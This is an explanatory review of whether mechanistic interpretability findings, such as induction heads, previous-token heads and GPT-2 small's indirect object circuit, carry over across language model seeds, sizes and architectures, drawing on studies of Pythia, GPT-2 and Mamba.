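# Do interpretability findings from a few language model families generalize?

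## The models interpretability studies, and what it means for a finding to carry over

Interpretability research tries to explain how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Much of the work on language models is called mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers look inside a network for the parts that produce some behaviour and the steps those parts carry out. They have to look because nobody writes down the procedures that the finished model follows. Developers design only the training process, which sets the model's parameters, or weights (millions or billions of numbers). *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as knowing its mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal with it.

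Interpretability research usually starts from one model. For example, a researcher might examine GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, and find a few components with a recognisable function. The result may or may not hold for a model from another developer, for one a thousand times larger, or for a second GPT-2 small trained from a different random starting point. Outsiders cannot inspect the internals of the leading commercial models, so their conclusions about those internals depend on results carrying over from other models.

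### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and revises these lists in a series of layers. It then uses the last token's final list to compute a score for every token that could come next. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) writes this computation as *a*₀ = *x* and *a*ₗ = *f*ₗ(*a*ₗ₋₁), where *x* is the input, *f*ₗ is the computation of layer *l*, and *a*_L, the result of the last layer *L*, is the output. The intermediate results *a*ₗ are the model's activations. They change with every input, whereas the weights inside *f*ₗ stay fixed after training.

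Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads in each. An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. A previous-token head, for example, attends to the token just before the current one, so that at "Angeles" the model also has "Los" to work with. The MLP processes each token position on its own, and its units are called neurons. A very small number of neurons can have a large effect on the output. In *NNsight and NDIF*, which presents software for experiments on model internals, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) set three neurons in one layer of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B to a fixed value on the prompt "The truth is the". The model then produced words with the opposite meaning, such as "lie" in place of "truth".

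### Features, circuits and interventions

Early studies often tried to explain models one neuron at a time. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and Sharkey and colleagues report the same of attention heads. Researchers therefore also look for features, which are directions in a model's activations that represent something a person can name. A cat feature, for instance, is a pattern over many neurons that becomes strong when the text is about cats. The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same activations can be broken into features in more than one way, which makes it harder to say whether two models have "the same" features.

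A circuit is a small set of components and connections that accounts for a model's behaviour on one task. A well-known circuit in GPT-2 small compares years. When a prompt describes a war that lasted from 1732 to 17__, the model prefers to fill the blank with numbers above 32, and a limited set of attention heads and MLPs produces most of this preference. Researchers measure a circuit's faithfulness, which is the share of the whole model's performance on the task that remains when they disrupt everything outside the circuit.

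Claims about circuits rest mainly on interventions. Ablation removes or overwrites a component's output to see what the model can no longer do. If a researcher replaces one head's output with its average over many texts, and the model no longer gives the later years higher probability, the head mattered for the task. Activation patching copies an internal activation from one run into another to test its effect. For example, a researcher might copy a head's output from a run on "The keys on the table" into a run on "The key on the table". If the model now continues with "are", the copied output carries information that affects the choice of verb.

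Such experiments support less than researchers often want to claim. Joshi and colleagues sort the evidence by the three rungs of computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder: what correlates with a behaviour, what changes it under intervention, and what would have changed it in one particular case. An ablation reaches the second rung. It shows that the edit changes the behaviour on the prompts tested, but not that the circuit is the only one responsible. Joshi and colleagues cite a circuit that proved brittle when the prompts changed. They also cite cases in which a probe (a simple classifier that reads a concept off the activations) was highly accurate, but steering along the same direction (intervening on the activations while the model runs to change its behaviour) did not work reliably. Hu and colleagues add that activation patching results can vary with the metric and with how the researcher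 corrupts the prompt. A finding therefore depends on its prompts and measurements even within a single model. If a replication in a second model also changes the prompts or the metric, researchers cannot tell which change caused a different result.

### Which models researchers open

According to Sharkey and colleagues, most interpretability work studies three broad families of models: convolutional networks for images, text models based on BERT, and text models based on GPT. BERT, which Google released in 2018, fills in missing words using the words on both sides. GPT models predict the next word using only the words before it.

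No one seems to have counted, by name, the models used across the whole field. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) comes closest, but it covers only research on what transformers know about syntax. It reviewed 337 articles, with a cut-off of 31 July 2025, and extracted 3,074 results. BERT alone accounts for 30% of those results, BERT and its variants together for 58%, and the four most studied models (BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa and the multilingual mBERT) for 62%. Syntax research took off when BERT was new, so BERT's share there is not a guide to its share of circuit research, where GPT-2 has been the more common choice. Perhaps more important, only 13% of the studies covered both BERT-type and GPT-type models, and testing only one type cannot show whether a result holds for the other.

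Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues measured how capable the studied models were. For 184 papers from a 2024 survey of interpretability, they looked up the MMLU score of the largest open model in each paper. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with four options per question, so guessing scores about 25%. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied only models that scored below 40%, although much better open models were available by then. The sample predates current models, and the researchers estimated some missing scores from similar models, but the gap between the studied models and the better ones available was large.

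The choice of models has widened since. Neuronpedia, a public website where researchers browse SAE features and other internals of open models, gives a fair idea of which models are convenient to study. In November 2026 it listed 43, including GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M (from a family that the non-profit EleutherAI built for research), three Llama models, two of the Allen Institute's Olmo models and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. It also offered SAEs for a version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length. But 21 of the 43 were versions of Google's Gemma and 12 were versions of Alibaba's Qwen. Two developers therefore accounted for about three quarters of the list, so the concentration has mostly shifted rather than disappeared.

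Gemma seems to be far more prominent in interpretability than in research at large, and a likely reason is that Google DeepMind's interpretability team publishes large sets of ready-made SAEs for it. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million full-text articles for papers that use language models for any purpose, of which interpretability is only a small part. Among papers from the first half of 2026 that used more than one model family, 62.1% included Qwen, 41.3% Llama and only 14.6% Gemma. The comparison is rough, because the list above is of hosted models and these figures are shares of papers.

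The other reasons are mostly practical. Studying a model's internals requires its weights, which developers of commercial models seldom release. Hardware limits the choice further. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues put the practical ceiling for well-equipped labs at about 70 billion parameters, beyond which researchers must spread a model over many machines. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) covers seven model families, using the largest model from each family's latest release that fits on a single A100 graphics card. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) covers ten models but uses Llama 3.2 1B by default because it is the lightest. Researchers also return to models studied earlier, since anyone testing a new method wants a case where the answer is known. That is why Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for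 a simple mechanism* went back to GPT-2 small and the year-comparison task, and why *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) still uses GPT-2 small for three of its tasks. Studying how mechanisms form requires snapshots taken during training, and studying the effect of different starting points requires models trained from several random seeds. Few families besides Pythia supply both.

Choosing models by hardware can make differences between families hard to separate from differences in size or age. The seven models in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, for example, range from GPT-2 XL, with about 1.5 billion parameters, to a Gemma model with 27 billion. The older reference models are also built differently from most models developers now release. In GPT-2, every attention head has its own keys and values, the vectors that help determine where the head attends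 and what it moves. In grouped-query attention, which Llama 3 uses, several heads share one set of keys and values, so a "head" in Llama 3 is not quite the same sort of unit as a head in GPT-2. Raschka, in *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, counts grouped-query attention or a close relative of it in 96 of 138 language model architectures.

### From one model to the rest

The universality hypothesis holds that different networks learn the same features and circuits. Olah and colleagues discussed it for image networks in 2020 and argued that the direction of interpretability research depends on how far it is true. If it were true in the strongest sense, researchers could compile a kind of periodic table of features and look for the same entries in every model. If it were mostly false, they would have to focus on a few models of particular importance to society and "hope they stop changing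 every year". Olah and colleagues also considered a middle case, in which some lessons transfer and researchers must learn others again for each model.

An early test on language models is evidence against the strong version of the hypothesis, at least for neurons. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-2 models trained from five random seeds. It measured how closely the activations of every pair of neurons correlated over 100 million tokens, and found that between 1% and 5% of neurons had a counterpart that consistently activated on the same inputs. These neurons usually had a clear interpretation. The study did not test whether the remaining neurons jointly carry out the same computation in a different arrangement, so weaker forms of the hypothesis remain possible.

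The same doubt applies to whole circuits. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) reports that the smallest set of attention heads sufficient for one name-choosing task contains three heads in OpenAI's GPT-2 small, but two in each of five versions that a Stanford project trained from different seeds. Because the number is the same across all five seeds, the seed alone is a poor explanation for the difference. The Stanford project also used a different training recipe from OpenAI's.

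Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, treats the difficulty as a sampling problem. He defines a model instance by its architecture *A*, starting parameters *θ*, and training dataset *D*, so changing any of these produces a different instance. Every interpretability study examines one or a few instances, and most aim to draw conclusions about language models in general. Researchers in other sciences would justify that step by showing that their sample represents the population of interest, but nobody has defined the population for language models. It could be all transformers, all models trained on English web text, or all seeds of Pythia-70M, and each choice would support different conclusions. Existing models are also not a random sample of any of these populations, because developers build them for particular research or commercial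 purposes.

Testing whether a finding carries over also requires deciding what counts as "the same mechanism". Trott's *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* illustrates this with an invented result. Suppose a researcher examines Pythia-14M, which has six layers of four heads each, and finds two "noun phrase heads" that link adjectives to their nouns, such as "quick" and "brown" to "fox". The researcher reports them as heads 1 and 2 of layer 4. Read literally, this claim has almost no chance of holding in a model trained from another random seed, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two heads, along with all their weights, would not change what the model computes. If the finding generalizes, it must therefore do so in some broader form.

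Trott proposes five ways mechanisms in two models can correspond. The first is *function*. Two sets of noun phrase heads correspond in function if knocking out each set damages the same behaviour in its own model, wherever the heads are. He thinks this is probably the only strictly necessary condition. Correspondence in *position* can be absolute, as when both mechanisms are in layer 3, or relative, as when both are halfway up their models. These differ when the models have different depths, since layer 6 is the middle of a 12-layer model but an early layer of a 48-layer one. *Development* is when in training a mechanism appears. Trott cites studies in which several specialised circuits begin to form after the model has seen roughly 2 to 10 billion tokens.

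*Relation* concerns how a component works with others. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts what followed it. It relies on a previous-token head to do this, so a true counterpart in a new model should rely on one too. *Configuration*, the most speculative of the five, is a match in the weights themselves. For example, the weights of all previous-token heads might fall in one region of weight space, the space of all possible weight settings. Trott knew of no one who had checked for such a match even in induction heads, the best-studied case. He then examined development and position himself, using previous-token heads in Pythia models trained from different random seeds.

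### Four kinds of transfer

Trott's scheme compares mechanisms. Someone who wants to use an interpretability result also needs to know whether the technique works on other models and whether acting on the result has the same consequences there. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish whether methods transfer from whether conclusions do. Conclusions can be about what a model computes, where it computes it, or what an intervention achieves. The table shows what these four kinds of transfer, one for methods and three for conclusions, would mean for the invented noun phrase heads.

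| Kind of transfer | What must hold in the second model | Example: noun phrase heads found in Pythia-14M |
|---|---|---|
| Method | The same technique works there | The search that picked out the two heads also picks out heads in Llama that pass the same tests |
| Mechanism | The same algorithm is found there | Llama also attaches adjectives to nouns by means of attention heads, and not, say, in its MLPs |
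| Location | The mechanism sits in the same place | The heads are in layer 4 again, or at the same fraction of the model's depth |
| Effect | Acting on the mechanism has the same practical result | Ablating the heads makes Llama confuse which adjective belongs to which noun, to a similar degree |

Mechanism transfer covers Trott's functional correspondence and, where a mechanism has several parts, the relational one. Location transfer is his positional correspondence.

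Method transfer is the easiest kind of generalization to demonstrate and to overrate. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, applies one circuit-discovery algorithm to models from six families (GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Microsoft's Phi) on two tasks, without tuning it for any family. A run takes between 86 and 366 seconds. Because a method can run on a model without working on it, the toolkit compares each circuit it finds with random and size-matched alternatives. Such controls are necessary because, as Joshi and colleagues note, automatic scores for feature descriptions can be high even on random structure.

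Trott considers the objection that, with searches this quick, generalization hardly matters because a researcher can analyse each new model from scratch. He replies that a theory of which models share which mechanisms would still be worth having, as a measure of understanding and as a vocabulary for describing the separate results. His reply is fair but concedes much of the objection for open models. A stronger answer is that outsiders cannot rerun the analysis on a model whose weights they do not have. Even with the weights, a fresh search returns only a list of components, and somebody must still work out whether they do what their supposed counterparts did.

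The remaining three can also carry over without one another. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training and model size while the components that carried it out changed, so the mechanism transferred but its location did not. An effect can carry over without the mechanism, because ablating a head that supplies the input to a computation may do the same damage as ablating a head that performs it. A mechanism can also carry over without its effect. After an ablation, later components can partly make up for the loss, and the amount of this self-repair varies from input to input. If it also varies between models, ablating the same mechanism could severely impair one model's performance and barely affect another's.

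## Previous-token heads and induction heads across seeds and sizes

The best-studied mechanism that language models may share is a pair of attention heads that continues a sequence from earlier in the prompt. Researchers at Anthropic first worked it out in two-layer models. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, then looked for it in models of up to 13 billion parameters.

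### How the two heads complete a repeated sequence

Suppose a prompt mentions someone with the invented name "Brindle Oake" and, a few sentences later, contains the word "Brindle" again. If each word is one token, the prompt has the form [A][B] … [A], where A is "Brindle" and B is "Oake". The model cannot have memorised an invented name during training, so it has to get "Oake" from the prompt. It can do so in three steps:

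1. At "Oake", a previous-token head attends to "Brindle" and adds information about it to the list of numbers for "Oake". That list now describes both the token itself and the token before it.
2. At the second "Brindle", an induction head in a later layer computes a query, a vector that it compares with the key at every earlier position. The key at "Oake" now reflects the preceding "Brindle", so it gives the best match.
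3. The induction head attends to "Oake" and copies information about it to the current position, which raises the score of "Oake" as the next token.

The induction head attends to the token *after* the earlier "Brindle", which is why it needs the previous-token head. A head normally computes the key at a position from that position's list alone, and the list for "Oake" contains nothing about "Brindle" until the previous-token head adds that information. The previous-token head must therefore be in an earlier layer, so an ordinary one-layer model cannot form induction heads.

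Tracing these steps in the weights is difficult in large models, so Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour. They give the model a random sequence of tokens followed by the same sequence again. An induction head attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching) and raises that token's score (copying). Because the tokens are random, a head cannot meet these criteria by favouring words that would be plausible in ordinary text.

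A behavioural definition makes it easy to search new models, but heads can meet it in different ways. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a second method, in which an earlier head at the second "Brindle" attends to the first "Brindle" and copies its *position* in the text. The induction head then attends to the next position. Anthropic's own models cannot use this method because they do not add information about position to the lists that pass between layers. The GPT-2 induction heads behave the same way as those that use the first method, but the earlier head they rely on is not a previous-token head, so they would fail a strict application of Trott's relational test.

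### What the original study showed, and in which models

Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 transformers. Some were small models of one to six layers, with or without MLPs, trained for the study. Others were larger Anthropic models, ranging from 13 million parameters and 4 layers to 13 billion parameters and 40 layers. Each model was trained only once, so the results can be compared across sizes but not across seeds.

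Their main claim was about in-context learning, which they defined broadly as the improvement in a model's predictions as it gets more text. They measured it by how much the loss (the penalty for giving the actual next token a low probability) fell between the 50th token and the 500th. In models with at least two layers, this measure rose abruptly from under 0.15 nats (a unit for log-probabilities) to about 0.4 early in training, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models showed no abrupt rise and formed no induction heads.

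This evidence is consistent but correlational. Olsson and colleagues point out that training may have reached the stage at which heads in different layers begin to work together, so other mechanisms that need two layers could have formed at the same time. They also had only 14 or 15 snapshots of each large model, too few to show a close match in timing.

To test for causation, they changed the architecture so that a head could mix the keys of neighbouring positions. The new key at position *j* is σ(*α*)*k*ⱼ + (1 − σ(*α*))*k*ⱼ₋₁, where *k*ⱼ is the ordinary key and σ(*α*) is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. This gives a head information about the preceding token without needing an earlier layer. One-layer models with the change acquired the in-context learning that ordinary one-layer models lack, and two-layer models acquired it sooner than usual. The experiment suggests that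 induction is sufficient for the improvement, though a large model could still rely on something else.

The ablations are better evidence, but they cover only the small models. Almost all in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads in the small models without MLPs. Olsson and colleagues considered the ablations only suggestive for small models with MLPs, because MLPs can interact with a head's output in ways that make it hard to judge the head's importance by removing it. They had no full set of ablations for the large models, because the compute required grows faster than model size. They rated their evidence that induction heads account for *most* in-context learning as strong and causal in small attention-only models, but as medium and correlational in large ones.

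Olsson and colleagues published replications by two outside researchers with their paper. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that previous-token heads and induction heads appeared reliably together in two-layer attention-only models. When he and his colleagues replaced the previous-token head's attention with perfect attention to the preceding token, they recovered 99% of the loss caused by ablating the head. Replacing the induction head's attention with a simple induction pattern recovered only about 65%, or about 75% when the pattern also matched on the last two tokens. The standard description is therefore nearly complete for the previous-token head but less complete for the induction head. Tom Lieberum, then a student at the University of Amsterdam, applied the behavioural definition to GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, an earlier EleutherAI family, and found probable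 induction heads in both.

The location of the heads generalized less well. Induction heads formed in the last layer of Anthropic's small attention-only models and more in the second-to-last layer of its five- and six-layer models with MLPs. In the 24- and 40-layer models, most were in the first half of the layers, but Lieberum found his candidates mostly from the middle layers onward. Trott cites Olsson and colleagues for the view that induction heads tend to occupy similar relative positions across models, but these figures seem to support that only loosely.

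### The dispute over learning from examples

Many researchers use "in-context learning" more narrowly to mean learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. For example, a prompt might give three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word to translate. Copying an earlier token does not help here because the correct answer has not appeared in the prompt.

Olsson and colleagues thought that induction heads might still be responsible, by matching tokens that are similar rather than identical. In their 13-billion-parameter model, one head that met the definition on random tokens also attended to the right words when the model translated between English, French and German. Another was given lines such as "June grape: 1", in which the number depended on whether the line paired a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit, and it directed about 65% of its attention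 to earlier lines of the correct type. Olsson and colleagues present these selected examples as making the idea plausible. The examples do not show how much of the model's performance depends on such heads.

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), by Yin and Steinhardt, concludes instead that function vector heads drive in-context learning. The output of these heads carries a compact representation of the task that the examples demonstrate. Yin and Steinhardt ablated both function vector heads and induction heads, using accuracy on tasks with a few examples as their main measure. They treat the two kinds of head as distinct mechanisms and find most induction heads in the early-middle layers and function vector heads slightly deeper.

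The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The causal evidence from Olsson and colleagues concerns average loss in small models, whereas Yin and Steinhardt mainly measure task accuracy. Ordinary text repeats many names and phrases, so heads that copy can reduce average loss considerably while contributing little to a translation task. But given the dispute, finding induction heads in a new model is not enough to support the common inference that the model uses them to learn from examples.

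A fair test of that inference also needs a control, because removing any group of heads may do some damage. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) describes one for models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, ablating the 2% of heads in each layer that score highest for copying and, separately, the same number of heads chosen at random. If both ablations lowered performance equally, the models would have induction-like heads that were not especially important.

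### Previous-token heads in 36 Pythia models

Trott compared previous-token heads, which he calls 1-back heads, across random seeds, which Olsson and colleagues could not do. He examined 36 Pythia models, nine seeds at each of four sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), at 16 checkpoints during training. At each checkpoint, he ran the model on sentences from ten English stories of about 1,000 words each.

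For each head *h* and each sentence of *n* tokens, he calculated the average attention from a token to the one before it:

*R*ₕ = (1 / (*n* − 1)) · Σ *A*ₕ(*i*, *i* − 1), summed from *i* = 2 to *n*

Here *A*ₕ(*i*, *j*) is the share of the head's attention that goes from token *i* to token *j*. The sum starts at the second token because the first has no token before it. In a four-token sentence, a head that gives the preceding token 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 of its attention scores 0.8. Trott then took the highest-scoring head in each model at each checkpoint.

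Strong attention to the preceding token emerged at around 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens, in all four sizes. A single curve fitted to all 36 models, with the logarithm of the training step as its only input, explained 95% of the variation in a model's highest score (R² = 0.95). The average correlation between trajectories was 0.99 for two seeds of the same size and 0.95 for models of different sizes. Larger models developed previous-token heads slightly earlier and faster, and their best heads reached higher scores.

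Any set of models that changed at roughly the same time would produce a high R², because scores are low in every model before the onset and much higher afterwards. Pythia has no saved checkpoint between steps 512 and 1,000, which limits how precisely anyone can date the onset. All 36 models came from one family and had the same training data, so the result shows that timing is stable across seeds and sizes, but not that a Llama or Qwen model would follow the same schedule.

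The layer varied much more. In Pythia-14M, the strongest previous-token heads were in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. Across the four sizes, Trott found some evidence of a peak in the middle layers, but little consistency. Averaged over all heads, attention to the preceding token was lower in later layers. When Trott instead divided a head's attention to the preceding token by its attention to the current one, the layer results changed, while the timing results stayed essentially the same.

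Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, found a similar split while studying how Pythia handles ambiguous words. "Lamb", for instance, means food in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". In all nine seeds of Pythia-14M, they looked for heads that attend from the ambiguous noun to the word that settles its meaning. The key head was in layer 3 in roughly half the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest, but in both cases attention to the settling word changed most between training steps 1,000 and 2,000.

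This is weaker confirmation than it may seem, because Rivière and Trott used the same nine seeds as the earlier experiment. In their sentences, the word that settled the noun's meaning always came directly before the noun, so a plain previous-token head would score well, and the two studies may have partly located the same heads. Both studies still found that changing the seed can move an important head by a layer, which is a sixth of the depth of a six-layer model. A researcher who had examined only one seed could have reported layer 3 as a property of Pythia-14M, when the layer varies with the seed.

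### Why these heads are a favourable case

Trott chose previous-token heads because he expected them to generalize. Knowing the preceding token helps predict the next one in almost any text, so training favors such heads in every model. Induction heads similarly help prediction wherever text repeats. Both kinds of head are also simple enough for small models to learn.

The definitions of these heads also help the findings generalize. "Attends to the preceding token" refers only to tokens and their order, which every language model of this kind has to process. A head that tracks sarcasm, or even adjectives, would be defined by a category that people devised, and another model might represent that category with different boundaries or divide it among several components.

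For these reasons, success here is limited evidence about more complicated mechanisms. Trott describes the experiment as something like a lower bound, because if findings generalize at all, they should do so for a simple head across seeds of one model. The variation in layer is arguably more informative than the agreement in timing. If the location of even a simple head changes with the seed, researchers who find a more complex function in a particular layer should check several seeds, where they exist, before treating that layer as typical. More complex mechanisms may have more constraints on their location. For example, an induction head that relies on a previous-token head must be in a later layer, so the order of the two should be stable even if their exact layers vary.

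### What an attention pattern does not prove

Trott's score measures only where a head attends, and he did not ablate the heads to test what information they move or whether later layers use it. He therefore calls them "putative" previous-token heads.

In their models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that attend to the same tokens as induction heads but *lower* those tokens' scores. A search based only on attention patterns would have counted them as induction heads.

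The test sentences can also make a head look more specialised than it is. In the main version of Pythia-14M, Rivière and Trott found a head in layer 3 that gave the settling word 76% of its attention on average, so it looked specialised for resolving ambiguity. But when they separated the settling word from the ambiguous noun, as in "friendly sort of lamb", the head attended mainly to "of", the token directly before the noun. A second head in the same layer still attended to "friendly", but neither head consistently attended to the settling word when it was a verb or a noun. In Pythia-410M, several heads attended to the settling word in all these versions.

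Heads with better attention patterns did not have larger effects when ablated. Rivière and Trott ablated the selected heads by setting their query and key weights to zero, then measured how well the model's internal representations still matched human judgments of whether two uses of a word were related. In Pythia-14M, ablating the selected heads reduced the R² of this match by about 0.03 more than ablating other heads from the same layer, a substantial loss for a model whose R² was only 0.15. In Pythia-410M, the extra loss was about 0.001 on average across layers, and there was none in the layer that matched human judgments best. The larger model has 16 times as many heads, and Rivière and Trott suggest that some of them have overlapping functions.

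## The indirect object circuit of GPT-2 small in other models

Previous-token heads and induction heads each perform one simple operation. In GPT-2 small, both are also part of a larger circuit, which *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced from the model's input to its output. This circuit is a harder test of generalization than a single kind of head because it has several parts that depend on one another.

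### How GPT-2 small chooses the name

The task, indirect object identification, uses prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary". In each prompt, the correct name is the one that appears only once.

Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Their main measure was the logit difference, the score (logit) of the correct name minus that of the repeated one. It averaged 3.56 across 100,000 prompts, and a difference of that size makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the other. GPT-2 small preferred the correct name on 99.3% of the prompts.

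To find the heads responsible, they worked backwards from the output using path patching, a form of activation patching that changes a head's output only along chosen routes through the model. They replaced the head's output with its output on a similar prompt containing three unrelated names. If the logit difference fell, that route carried information that mattered for the task. They first found the heads that affect the output directly, then the heads that influence those, and so on. On the example prompt, the circuit works as follows:

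1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record its position. Induction heads get the same information by another route. They attend to "and", the token after the first "John", with the help of previous-token heads.
2. At the last token, "to", S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, here "John") attend to the second "John" and pick up this information. Their output makes the name-mover heads attend less to "John".
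3. The name-mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its score.

Wang and colleagues tested the three name-mover heads by simulating what each would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The name movers receive information more about where the repeated name is than about which name it is. When Wang and colleagues altered only the position information from the duplicate-token and induction heads, the logit difference fell by at least 88% of the drop caused by patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the name but keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect. Induction heads therefore function differently here than in the previous section. They meet the usual behavioural definition on random tokens, but in this circuit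 their output points to an earlier position.

The circuit also has negative name movers, which attend to the correct name but lower its score. Wang and colleagues speculate that this may limit the penalty for confident mistakes. Backup name movers take over the copying if the regular name movers are missing. In all, the circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

### What the circuit leaves unexplained

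When Wang and colleagues replaced the output of the heads outside the circuit with averages over the three-name prompts, the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. These averages preserve whatever all the prompts have in common, including the fact that a name should come next, so the circuit explains which name GPT-2 small chooses but not why it produces a name at all. They also left every MLP intact. Removing any single MLP after the first did little harm, but removing all of those later MLPs made the model unable to do the task, and nobody had worked out what they contribute.

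When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, they expected the circuit to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because eight backup heads took over. This led them to test the circuit for completeness, meaning whether it contains everything the model uses. If it does, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should have similar effects. The effects were similar when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But a search for the worst case found sets whose removal left the logit differences of the circuit and the full model up to 3.09 apart, which is 87% of the original logit difference.

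A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came even closer to the full model's performance, missing by 0.1 compared with 0.46 for the 26-head circuit. It would have been judged the better explanation on faithfulness alone, but it failed the easier completeness tests.

On this account, the model relies on detecting a repeated name, so repeating the other name too should confuse it. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause did raise the error rate from 0.7% to 23%, whereas an extra mention of "John" lowered it to 0.4%.

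Wang and colleagues also did a preliminary analysis of GPT-2 medium, the next larger model in the family. As in GPT-2 small, a small set of heads directly affected the output, but some of them attended to neither name, so the circuit was not exactly the same in the two models.

### The same steps in Pythia

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) made a much fuller comparison in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They searched for circuits in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at 154 checkpoints over 300 billion tokens of training. Besides choosing names, the models had to compare years, match verbs to their subjects and choose gendered pronouns.

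The search used edge attribution, which uses gradients to estimate how much corrupting each connection, or edge, between components would change the model's performance. Tigges and colleagues then kept the smallest set of top-scoring edges that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance. For the name task they used 70 prompts, because larger sets did not give significantly better results. To corrupt the prompts, they replaced the second "John" with "Mary", whereas Wang and colleagues had used three unrelated names.

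Tigges and colleagues also repeated the path patching to find out what the heads do. They classified heads by their behaviour and calculated what share of the effect at each step came from heads of the expected kind. For the last step, for example, they calculated the share of all direct effects on the logit difference that came from name movers and from copy-suppression heads, which lower the logits of tokens that have already appeared.

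Every model tested from 160 million parameters up used broadly the same algorithm, while Pythia-70M never learned the task. The last step scored above 70% and the earlier steps generally above 50%, and the scores stayed fairly stable after the circuit formed. Name-mover heads appeared at similar points in training across model sizes, after about 2 to 8 billion tokens.

The thresholds were lenient, however. A head could count as a name mover with a copying score just above 10%, while the name movers in GPT-2 small scored above 95%. Tigges and colleagues also required that removing the head reduce performance, and they acknowledge that such thresholds can be arbitrary. The scores are good evidence that known kinds of head account for most of the effect at the last step. Other mechanisms could still be involved, particularly at the earlier steps, where unclassified heads could account for up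 to about half the effect.

There were also several differences from GPT-2 small, the most interesting of which concerns copy suppression. Copy-suppression heads hurt performance in GPT-2 small because they lower the score of the correct name, but they help in Pythia. By the time the information reaches these heads in Pythia, both names already have high scores, and the heads lower the score of the one that has appeared more often, "John". In the terms of the first section, the component transfers but its effect on performance is reversed.

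Pythia-160M had no duplicate-token heads in its circuit, although the larger models did. Heads also changed roles during training. In Pythia-160M, head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion, but other heads compensated and the model's performance held up. This head is also in an earlier layer than the name movers in GPT-2 small, which are in layers 9 and 10, although both models have 12 layers.

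For the name task, larger models tended to have circuits with more components (*r* = 0.72). Tigges and colleagues suggest that larger models spread each role over more heads. But the correlation covers only a handful of model sizes and includes Pythia-70M, which cannot do the task, so its "circuit" is hard to interpret.

Tigges and colleagues say they cannot tell whether their results hold beyond Pythia, whose models share an architecture and training setup. GPT-2 small adds a second family, but it is only one model, and it was analysed with different corrupted prompts. They also caution that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms. For this simple task, the evidence suggests that the models share the outline of the mechanism, but there is little sign that they share its location.

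### A model without attention heads

Mamba is a more demanding case because it is a recurrent model with no attention heads. Each layer carries a fixed-size state through the text and updates it at every token. In simplified form, the update is *h*ₜ = *A*ₜ*h*ₜ₋₁ + *B*ₜ*x*ₜ, where *x*ₜ is the layer's input at token *t* and *h*ₜ is the state. *A*ₜ controls how much of the old state remains, and *B*ₜ controls what the layer adds. An attention head at the end of the prompt can attend directly to "Mary", but a Mamba layer can use information from earlier tokens only if its state still contains it.

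In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied a version of Mamba with 370 million parameters, the smallest that did the task well (about 96% accuracy). They adapted edge attribution to Mamba, treating each token position separately, and partially reverse-engineered a circuit. They consider this initial evidence that circuit-discovery tools work well on Mamba, which is a claim about whether methods transfer.

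Whether Mamba has "the same circuit" depends on whether the components must match or only the steps. Mamba has no attention heads, so it cannot contain name-mover or S-inhibition heads, and nothing in it corresponds to moving a head's attention from one name to another. It could still follow the same steps: detect that "John" has occurred twice, use that to exclude "John", and output the other name. To establish this, researchers would have to find where Mamba's state records the repetition and show that altering this information changes which name the model outputs.

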